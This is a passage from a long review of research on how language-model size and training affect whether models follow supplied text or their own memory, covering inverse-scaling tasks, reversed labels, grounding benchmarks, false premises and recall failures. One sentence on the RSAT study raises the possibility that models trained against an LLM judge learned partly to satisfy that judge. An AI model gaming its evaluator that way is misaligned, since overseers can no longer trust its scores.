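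A U-shaped curve can also arise without a distractor. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes repeated training runs on a simple counting task. As the models grew wider, average accuracy fell and then rose, but accuracy among the successful runs (those that reached at least 50%) rose steadily. The average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Wei and colleagues had only one model of each size, so they couldn't check for this.

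### Examples with the labels reversed

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether models would follow examples that contradict what they learned in training. They gave each model 16 short texts for each label, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and then a new text to label. In the main test they reversed the labels, so that enthusiastic reviews were marked "negative", but scored the answers by the labels' ordinary meanings. A model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score 0%, and random guessing would score 50%.

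Across six tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with every label reversed. With reversed labels, GPT-3 models with roughly 350 million to 175 billion parameters scored no lower than chance, while the lowest score among PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters was 31%. The researchers conclude that large models can override what they know about labels and small ones can't.

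The PaLM models provide the best evidence for an effect of size because they share their training data and method. The OpenAI comparison is weaker, partly because the size of text-davinci-002 is unknown. The researchers also class the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as small because it behaves like the smaller GPT-3 models, which makes the conclusion partly circular.

Existing knowledge still made the reversed rule harder to follow. A score of 22.5% means that text-davinci-002 followed the reversed rule on at most 77.5% of the texts, compared with 90.3% for the ordinary rule. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones.

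Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, had mixed effects. Flan-PaLM, the tuned version of PaLM, never fell below chance, even with every label reversed. But it was better at learning arbitrary labels. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM outperformed PaLM of the same size by 9.6% and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They conclude that instruction tuning improved the models' ability to learn from examples but increased their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

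*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) finds the same effect of size in both original and chat versions of several models, but describes it less favourably, as greater sensitivity to noise. If someone had mislabelled the examples by accident, the larger models would be the ones to copy the mistake. The test is also an easy case for overriding memory, because thirty-two consistent examples make the intended rule much clearer than one surprising sentence in a document would.

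### The contest tasks on newer models

PaLM and GPT-3 are several generations old, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested the newer models Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the contest's tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, where the largest PaLM model had scored 76%. Most also answered nearly every question correctly on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra.

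The experiment varied how long each model reasoned and did not test the effect of size. On Resisting Correction, all three models did better with more reasoning. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved and the other two hardly changed. These results suggest that the old declines didn't simply continue as models improved, but they can't show how much of the change came from size and how much from training.

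Longer reasoning can also make a model worse at picking out the relevant information in a prompt. In one test they designed, Gema and colleagues mentioned a board game and a video game, added irrelevant details such as a 13% probability that the games were imported, and asked how many games there were. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 without reasoning, but after reasoning at length it answered 26, which is twice 13. On questions of this kind, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer.

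*MatheMagic* (2025) compares two sizes of Qwen2.5 on a task much like Redefine. The task changes the rules of arithmetic and gives the model worked examples of the new rules. Ordinary arithmetic then gives the wrong answer on most problems. As the number of examples grew, the 32-billion-parameter model began to adapt, though incompletely. The 7-billion-parameter model at first relied less on ordinary arithmetic, then returned to it. The larger model did better, the opposite of PaLM's trend on Redefine.

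Pictures can also conflict with familiar associations. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) showed models photographs from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, each paired with one true statement and two plausible false ones. For example, one photograph showed a khanjar, a traditional dagger, and a false statement called it a ceremonial sword. The researchers counted how often a model that accepted the true statement also accepted at least one false one.

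Larger models generally made this mistake less often. The improvement was clear across Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 32 billion parameters, but smaller in Gemma 3, where it levelled off among the larger models. Larger models may improve partly because they are less prone to agreeing with whatever statement they are given. This tendency was strong in AIN, a model built for Arabic. In Arabic dialects, it accepted 97% of the true statements, but in 79% of those cases it also accepted a false one.

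*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 types of image question, including jigsaw puzzles and questions that combine several views, on which larger models did worse than smaller ones in at least three of the four model families tested. Many of these questions seem to test perception more than the ability to answer from the image instead of from memory, so they don't show that stronger memory caused the worse results.

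### Answering from real documents

FACTS Grounding, the document test by Cheng and colleagues, is closer to everyday use. Each prompt combines a request written by a person, a document of up to 32,000 tokens in a field such as law, medicine or finance, and an instruction to use only that document. A response counts as correct if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support. The table shows these scores alongside scores for factual questions answered from memory. The first four rows compare a company's smaller or cheaper model with its main one, although the companies don't publish the sizes. The last three compare an older model with its successor.

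| Models compared | From the document | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini → GPT-5 | 58.3 → 69.6 | 16.0 → 55.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast → Grok 4 | 43.1 → 54.7 | 15.8 → 58.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9 → 74.2 | 30.7 → 63.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet → Claude 4.5 Opus | 61.8 → 62.1 | 29.0 → 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 → 69.0 | 63.2 → 76.4 |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 69.6 → 50.0 | 55.8 → 43.2 |
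| Claude 4.1 Opus → Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.8 → 62.1 | 33.2 → 30.6 |

In the first three rows, the main model did much better from memory and also better from the document. The two Claude 4.5 models were too close to separate. If extra knowledge generally made models less faithful to ordinary documents, we would expect the main models in these rows to do worse from the document. Gemini 3 Pro is the only successor that fits this trade-off, gaining 13 points from memory and losing 5 from the document. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

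Small differences between models mean little because the automatic judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings on 76% of responses, and GPT-5 on 72%. A judge that approved every response would have agreed on about 79% but missed every unsupported claim.

Scores from different versions of the test can't show whether models have improved. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a top score of 83.6% on the original version, compared with 74.2% on the version in the table. The two versions used the same prompts but different judges. According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led the test in March 2026 with 76.2%.

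A larger problem for this view is that ordinary documents seldom contradict what a model remembers, so the test mainly detects added or distorted claims. A model could score well and still answer "Paris" when a document says the Olympics were held on Mars. The same problem affects leaderboards for summaries of ordinary documents, such as the one run by Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents.

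Even when text and memory agree, larger models don't always draw more of their answer from the text. Tao and colleagues gave models 50 sentences of context and found that 67% of the statements from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 followed from the text, compared with 72% for the 70-billion-parameter version. But the share was 69% for both Mistral 7B and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. The prompt did not forbid additions from memory, so a lower share wasn't necessarily a failure to follow instructions.

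### Size helps more after training for faithfulness

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, found that faithfulness improved steeply with model size, but only after they trained the models specifically to support their answers. The models answered questions about tables and cited cells as support for each step of their reasoning. A separate language model estimated the probability that the cited cells supported each step, and the faithfulness score was the average of these probabilities.

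| Model family and stage | 1 to 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, before this training | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| Qwen 2.5, after examples only | 0.149 | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Qwen 2.5, after examples and reward | 0.847 | 0.946 | 0.977 |
| Llama 3, before this training | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3, after examples only | 0.192 | 0.269 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3, after examples and reward | 0.480 | 0.735 | 0.972 |

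The first stage of training used sample answers to teach the format, and the second used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and well-supported steps. The scores before training were low partly because the models often failed to produce the required format. After the first stage, nearly all of them produced it, but their citations seldom supported their reasoning. In a test without the faithfulness reward, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

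Larger models seem to have benefited more from the reward, especially in the Llama family. However, the same language model supplied both the reward and the final score, so the models may have learned partly to satisfy that judge. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy note that human evaluation is still needed. The tables also weren't altered to contradict well-known facts.

### Attention and recurrent models

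The benefit of size may also depend on a model's architecture. Unlike an attention model, which can refer back to each earlier token, a recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token. This takes less computation on long texts but can lose details. In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) compared the two designs and hybrids of them on 20 tasks. They averaged the scores from some of these tasks into a faithfulness score out of 100.

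Faithfulness rose with size mainly in the attention models. Between the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, it rose from 35.6 to 40.6 in Gemma 2 but only from 36.6 to 37.6 in RecurrentGemma, a hybrid from the same developer. Mamba, a recurrent family, stopped improving at about 130 million parameters, while Pythia, an attention family, kept improving into the billions. The smallest Mamba model was already as faithful as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the recurrent models' disadvantage was that they gained less from size.

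The researchers also replaced a quarter or half of the attention layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with Mamba layers and retrained them. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers in other copies and retrained those. Instruction tuning then raised faithfulness by more than 4 points in the attention-only models and by less than 0.2 in the hybrids. But the hybrids had started higher, and the two designs finished within half a point of each other. All these models were about the same size, so the experiment doesn't test whether attention causes the larger gains from scaling.

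The same study shows that a rising average can hide worse performance on instructions that contradict a familiar phrase. Gemma 2's overall faithfulness rose between 2 and 9 billion parameters, but its score on Memo Trap, which tests such instructions, fell from 42.7 to 34.4. RecurrentGemma's Memo Trap score fell from 53.7 to 43.4. Pythia, Mamba and another recurrent family, Finch, improved on the test with size. However, they had trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with more than a trillion for the other models, so they may have memorised the sayings less firmly.

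## When text and memory disagree, is trusting memory a mistake?

Memo Trap's instruction makes clear which answer is right, but many other tests leave room for dispute. Suppose a model has to continue the text "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is". A researcher who studies misinformation would mark "Berlin" right, because the model resisted a false statement. A researcher who studies context-faithfulness would mark it wrong, because the model ignored the text. If larger models answer "Berlin" more often, the first researcher will report that scaling helps and the second that it does harm.

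Whether trusting memory is a mistake depends on more than the prompt. For a base model, "Munich" is a sensible prediction, because an author who has just called Munich the capital may well do so again. For an instruct model, the better answer depends on what the user wants.

### What the user wants to know

One researcher judges the answer by whether it is true ("resist falsehood"), and the other by whether it matches the document ("follow the source"). The table applies both rules to four cases.

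| Case | Text | Memory | Right under "resist falsehood" | Right under "follow the source" | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A news report names a company's new chief executive | new name | old name | new name | new name | new name |
| A web page recommends glue in pizza sauce | glue | no glue | no glue | glue | no glue |
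| An editor wants an exact copy of a letter that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1988 | 1988 | 1989 | 1989 | 1988 | 1988 |

The rule "resist falsehood" gives the wrong result for the user who redefined π and for the editor, and "follow the source" gives the wrong result for the cook. The pizza advice comes from a real case in May 2024, when Google's search summaries included advice to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the advice to a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article, both of which the summaries reported faithfully.

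When the question is about the text itself, the text determines the answer. Examples include summaries, transcriptions, questions about what a contract says, and questions that rely on the user's own definitions. The model should then use its memory at most to note that the text seems mistaken. When the user wants to know about the world and supplies the text as evidence, the reliability of both the text and the model's memory matters.

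Suppose that documents of a certain kind are right with probability c, that the model's memory of the subject is right with probability m, and that the two err independently. If they give different answers, they can't both be right. The odds that the document is right and memory wrong, compared with the reverse, are

$$\frac{c\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-c)}$$

which is greater than 1 exactly when c is greater than m. If 95% of documents are right and the model is right about capital cities 99.9% of the time, "Berlin" wins by about 53 to 1. If the question is about recent news, where the model's memory is right only 10% of the time, the same documents win by 171 to 1. Both answers may also be wrong, in which case the model should abstain.

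Pham Van and Tran derive a more general version, in which any further evidence about the two sources shifts the odds. They conclude that no policy fixed in advance can be best in every case. To test this, they asked models questions about facts in Wikidata, giving them the same question with correct facts, with the crucial fact missing, with a false fact in its place, or with both the true and false facts. The score was the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions.

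With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that mostly relied on the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were correct and between −57 and −74 when they were false. A method that scores 70 and −65 would average 56.5 if nine documents in ten were right, but −31 if only one in four was. Two methods that consulted memory first avoided such low scores when the facts were false, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were correct.

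A large disagreement between text and memory means that one of them is probably wrong, but it doesn't show which. The existing method AdaCAD gives the text more weight the more it changes the model's prediction. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reading false facts, that weight was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375 on average) or wrong (0.367).

### How strongly a word in the context pulls

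The Munich example comes from Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, who measured how the effect of a false sentence changes with model size. Before a model assigns probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is eᵈ times as probable. The researchers measured the pull of a word t as the change in its logit when they put a sentence containing it before the question:

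$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \text{no context})$$

A positive value means the word became more likely after appearing in the context. When this happens whether or not the word is relevant, researchers call it contextual entrainment.

Kukreja and colleagues tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 4.3 million prompts covering 47 kinds of fact. They fitted the results to a power law

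$$E(N) = aN^b$$

where E is the pull, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. If b is negative, the pull weakens as models grow. They then repeated the test on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

| Sentence before "The capital of Germany is" | Word measured | Pull, 111 million | Pull, 13 billion | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 | −0.258 |
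| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Dolphins are mammals. | mammals | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Telescope. | Telescope | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 | +0.156 |

The sentences are examples, and the figures are averages over all questions of each type. In Cerebras-GPT, a tenfold increase in parameters roughly halved the pull of a false statement and raised the pull of a random word by about two thirds. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models become better at copying from the context and at filtering out content that conflicts with what they learned in training. A random word makes no claim to filter out, so only the improvement in copying would affect its pull.

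They describe the largest model as four times more resistant to misinformation than the smallest. Under a "follow the source" rule, the same result makes it four times less responsive to the text. The sentence about Paris avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't mention Germany's capital, so "Berlin" is right under both rules. After related sentences of this kind, the largest model used context clearly better than the smallest. The smallest favoured the wrong word by 4.09 logits on average, while the largest favoured the right one by 4.37.

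Larger models were less likely to write the random word in place of the right answer, so the result for random words is less worrying than it looks. "Telescope" gets a bigger boost in the largest model, but that model already favors "Berlin" so much more strongly that the right answer's lead over the random word grew from 5.54 logits to 8.24.

After a false statement, the smallest Cerebras-GPT model preferred the false answer by 5.53 logits, or about 250 to 1. The largest preferred the true answer by 1.03 logits, or nearly 3 to 1. Without the statement, the largest model preferred the true answer by about 8 to 1, so the statement still had some effect. About a third of the fall in pull between the smallest and largest models comes from the false answer's higher starting logit. Without any context, that logit rose from 3.65 to 6.19, probably because larger models know that Munich is at least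 a German city.

All of these are base models of modest size, and each test depends on a single word after a very short context. The results can't show how a much larger assistant would treat a page of evidence that a user asked it to rely on.

### False premises in harder questions

*PHRBENCH* (2026) seems to contradict these results, because false material in the context reduced accuracy more in larger models. The researchers collected 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. They gave each question once with a true statement added and three or ten times with a false one, and sampled ten responses to each version. The added statements did not reveal the answer. For example, a question about which alcohol has the highest boiling point came with the false claim that branching strengthens the forces between molecules.

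The table shows three families of instruct models. The share of accuracy kept is the accuracy with a false statement divided by the accuracy with a true one. The last two columns give the share of responses that relied on the false statement and the share that explicitly corrected it. The other responses answered without using it.

| Model | True statement | False statement | Points lost | Accuracy kept | Relied on it | Corrected it |
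|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 84% | 32% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.5% | 38.0% | 6.5 | 85% | 60% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 46.8% | 39.6% | 7.2 | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 85% | 39% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 95% | 47% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 48.5% | 41.0% | 7.5 | 85% | 39% | 30% |
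| Qwen3, 235 billion | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 81% | 33% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.2% | 31.9% | 2.3 | 93% | 41% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 48.4% | 40.9% | 7.5 | 85% | 39% | 19% |

A false statement can lower a model's accuracy only on questions it would otherwise get right, and larger models get more questions right. This explains the whole trend in Qwen2.5, where the drop in accuracy doubled as models grew but models of every size kept about 85% of their accuracy. It can't fully explain the trend in Qwen3 or Llama 3.1, where larger models also kept a smaller share of their accuracy.

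The comparison with a true statement may partly explain that. If larger models make better use of a true statement, they lose more when a false one replaces it. Larger models may also be better at following a premise to its conclusion. The smallest Qwen3 model relied on the false statement in almost half its responses, but its overall accuracy barely fell, so its reliance rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one.

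Whether following the text counts as a mistake also depends on the scoring. One question asked for the period of a 10-hertz wave, with an added statement that the period doesn't depend on frequency. A model calculated the correct answer, 0.1 seconds, and noted the contradiction. It then chose "None of these" because it took the premise as given, and the researchers marked it wrong. In another case, the added statement was that chemotherapy is too dangerous for a certain cancer and should never be used. The model wrote that chemotherapy is the standard and most effective treatment, then chose surgery because the premise ruled chemotherapy out. Surgery is the wrong answer for an exam, but a doctor whose patient couldn't have chemotherapy might want this reasoning.

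False statements that misdescribed the particular problem did the most damage. In the three scientific subjects, they lowered scores by an average of 9.4 points, compared with 7.4 for statements that contradicted a general rule and 1.8 for pseudoscience, such as a claim that waves travel through the ether. In programming, one such misdescription was that two inputs would always be in ascending order, although an example in the task showed otherwise. Programmers routinely receive assurances like this from the people they work for, and rely on them.

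The two studies therefore don't directly conflict. Kukreja and colleagues measured how a false answer in the text affected the probability base models assigned to that same word. *PHRBENCH* measured how a false premise affected the final answers of instruct models on harder questions. Both found larger models better at countering false material in some way, since explicit corrections became more common with size in all three families. It is still unclear why the larger Qwen3 and Llama models kept a smaller share of their accuracy. A study could show how much of this is real vulnerability by comparing models only on questions that each can answer without help and marking every response under both rules.

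### Firm memories and implausible claims

Models don't treat every conflict alike. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They gave the models a page that contained the answer, then changed the answer by different amounts. For the maximum daily dose of one drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the original page and 45 mg from an altered one, but went back to 20 mg when the page gave 300 mg.

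| Model | Followed a wrong page when memory was right | Followed a right page when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Models differed far more in how often they followed wrong pages than in how often they followed right ones. Claude Opus, the larger of the two Claude models, followed right pages slightly more often than Sonnet and wrong pages slightly less often, so a model can be better at rejecting false text without ignoring more corrections. GPT-4o followed right pages as often as Opus did but wrong ones almost twice as often.

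Models also followed the page less often when their memory was stronger. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, it followed the page 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. GPT-4 also followed the page less when the prompt invited it to use reasonable judgement than when the prompt demanded strict adherence.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) helps explain why experiments on knowledge conflicts have given such different results. It compares an early study in which models kept their own answers 47% of the time with another in which they followed the text about 96% of the time. The early study changed only one name in a passage, so other details could reveal the change. The second study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Bi and colleagues also swapped names, which may be one reason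 GPT-4o followed their passages so rarely. But GPT-4o doesn't always follow fluent passages either. It often rejected Ming and colleagues' well-written case that wood is magnetic.

Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates are evidence against a general tendency of large, knowledgeable models to trust memory over text. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the user then presented a source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

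In those conversations, all five models tested gave up their answers less often when the subject was popular. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer for 85% of subjects in the most obscure third and 54% in the most popular third. The instruction in the prompt could have an even larger effect. When told to use only the document, the models almost always did. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the false sentence 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. A rate of 71% is a failure under either rule, because the user had said which source to use.

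*Task Matters* (2025) separates plausible contradictions of a model's beliefs from absurd ones. If a model believes that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage that attributes them to the planet's gravity is a plausible contradiction, and one that attributes them to a dance party is absurd. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of this work, GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that required its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the supplied text plausibly contradicted that knowledge.

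Search results often contain more than one view. Models in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers* (2026) recognised conflicts between documents more than 89.8% of the time. They needed more evidence to change an answer when the documents already disagreed, and changed it less often if the supporting document came first. Some prompts in *FutureBench* (2026) have the model choose between text and memory. One warns that the text may be inaccurate and tells the model to weigh it against its own knowledge, or to reply "NOT_SUPPORTED" if neither is sufficient.

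### Corrections that nobody asked for

A model asked for a summary has no such choice. Li and colleagues replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia passages and counted how often a summary used the original name instead of the replacement. They chose replacements in two ways. In the first, they added random noise to a numerical representation of the name and took the nearest word. In the second, they asked a language model for a plausible name of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein.

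With the noise-based replacements, GPT-4o restored the original name in 5.4% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 2.8%. These rates look low because most summaries mentioned neither the original name nor its replacement. The table instead gives restored names as a share of the cases in which the summary contained at least one of these names, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Noise-based replacement | Plausible replacement |
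|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.1% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 9.7% |

Larger models restored more names with both methods, and restoring them is plainly a mistake here. But the trend was much weaker with plausible replacements. The noise-based method can produce words that fit badly, so larger models may have restored more names partly because they were better at noticing that something was wrong. Size also isn't a reliable guide across model types. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini restored 41% of the noise-based replacements, compared with 25% for o1.

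The errors would matter most for names central to the passage, and there GPT-4o restored the original in 20.5% of all cases with noise-based replacements, four times its overall rate. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved the errors overall, so incomplete instructions caused some of them.

Some responses included both the name in the text and the one from memory. For example, when a text called Kilimanjaro the world's highest mountain, one response was that "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro" holds the record. For a teacher or an editor, this is much better than a silent correction because they can see that the text contained an error.

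### Search works only if the model accepts the result

Search is the usual remedy for missing facts, and Wu and colleagues' results show how much it can help. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of questions about recent news correctly from memory and 97.1% when given the right article. Across all six subjects, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 94.1%. A model that kept its own answers would lose this benefit, but GPT-4o kept its own in only 4.1% of the cases in which the supplied text was right and its memory was wrong.

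Search suits rare facts, because models most readily accept retrieved text over their own memory when that memory is weak. Well-known facts that have changed since training, such as who runs Twitter, are likely to cause more trouble, because the strength of a memory doesn't show whether it is out of date. But a strong memory also protects the model when a web page is wrong about a fact that hasn't changed.

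Adding related documents can make a model somewhat less likely to follow a wrong page. When Wu and colleagues added four, the rate at which GPT-4o followed wrong pages fell from 58% to 38%, while the rate for right pages fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus showed a smaller benefit, from 29% to 24% for wrong pages, and a larger drop for right pages, from 90% to 78%.

Another approach is to compare the model's confidence with and without the page. Wu and colleagues ranked each kind of confidence separately and kept the answer with the higher rank. On a test in which most pages were wrong, this method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which the model wrongly kept its own answer also rose, by their measure, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

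Pham Van and Tran built a system that lets the user state how often the documents are likely to be right. It also asks the model to write down what it knows before answering, and checks which of these notes recur over several attempts. When the supplied facts were false, Qwen3.5 with ordinary reading correctly answered 8% of the questions it could answer without the documents. With the notes, it correctly answered 67%. The system scored 45.3 on their Wikidata questions, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. But on questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, while the same model just reading the text scored 11.4.

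## Is the cause size, or the training that comes after?

A failure that appears in larger models may be caused by their later training rather than their size, since the two usually change together. Some experiments separate them by comparing base and instruct models of several sizes. Others test a single model at different stages of its later training, or with its written reasoning switched on and off.

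### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

More parameters can correct a wrong answer if the model never stored the fact, but they may not help if the model stored the fact and fails to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart. They gave 13 models ten tasks on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight responses per task, with and without thinking, for more than 4 million responses in total.

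To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, cut off just before the answer. In one task the model completed the text, and in another it answered a question that replaced the last sentence. Developers almost always train on Wikipedia, so the passage recreates the setting in which the model probably learned the fact. The researchers counted a fact as stored, or "encoded," if more than half of the graded responses to either task were right. They turned off the model's thinking so that it couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

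They then asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the second part of the fact, such as the club where Oasis played their first gig, and two asked the reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it got most of its responses right on all four.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

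The gap between storage and recall is exaggerated because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to show storage, but all four questions to show recall. A hypothetical model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks would pass at least one storage task 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. Its scores would resemble the real ones even though it has no special difficulty with recall.

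Other results are better evidence of a recall problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. When questions came with four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. A model that had never stored the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk should struggle with the reversed question with or without the answer choices. Thinking also raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

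Rare facts showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. When it answered without thinking first, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Some errors that earlier studies attributed to missing knowledge may therefore have been recall failures.

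The effect of size is clearest in Google's Gemma 3 family. Between 1 and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that the model hadn't stored fell from 85% to 23%. Recall failures became more common, reaching as much as 40% of all facts when the models answered without thinking. This increase doesn't show that larger models are worse at retrieving what they have stored, because recall can fail only on stored facts, and the smallest model had stored only about 15% of them.

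Models may still have facts to learn despite a storage rate of 95% to 98%. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, and developers often include it in training more than once. When Li tested 93 open models on more obscure questions, accuracy still rose with size. For the best models, recall may be the main problem with encyclopedic facts, while storage remains the main problem with more obscure ones.

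A model that can answer a question may not answer it correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test, measured this with 544 easy prompts in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but got every try right on only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest of these scores, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

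Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries would succeed on all four 89% of the time. The test is also weak evidence about factual recall, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. In one prompt, for example, the model had to count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

### When the right answer comes close

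Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its answer. The same answer can begin with different tokens, which splits its probability. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and all the accepted first tokens totalled 0.501. The most probable single token, at 0.312, was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer. The software always picked the most probable token, so it wrote the wrong answer.

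The researchers measured the total probability of the right answer's possible beginnings:

$$P_{\text{mass}}(c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid Q)$$

Here Q is the question, c is the right answer, and S_c is the set of first tokens of its accepted names. They called a wrong final answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2. The table shows their results for Llama instruct models on 3,000 trivia questions.

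| Parameters | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | First token wrong | First token right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 84 | 317 |
| 3 billion | 2,054 | 577 | 28% | 157 | 420 |
| 8 billion | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 178 | 479 |
| 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 170 | 610 |

In the Qwen models, the share rose from 16% at 0.8 billion parameters to 41% at 72 billion. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models know more but also "misfire more often on what they know".

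The number of commitment failures rose with model size, but larger models also had the right answer within reach on many more questions. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave 441 right answers and the 70-billion-parameter one gave 1,341. Adding the commitment failures to the right answers gives an estimate of how often the right answer was within reach. Failures made up 48% of these cases in the smallest Llama model and 37% in the largest. In Qwen, they fell from 65% to 42%. The estimate assumes that every right answer also met the 0.2 threshold, which was nearly true in the one model for which the researchers give the figure (840 of 883). By this measure, larger models failed less often when the right answer was within reach, and they also made fewer errors in total.

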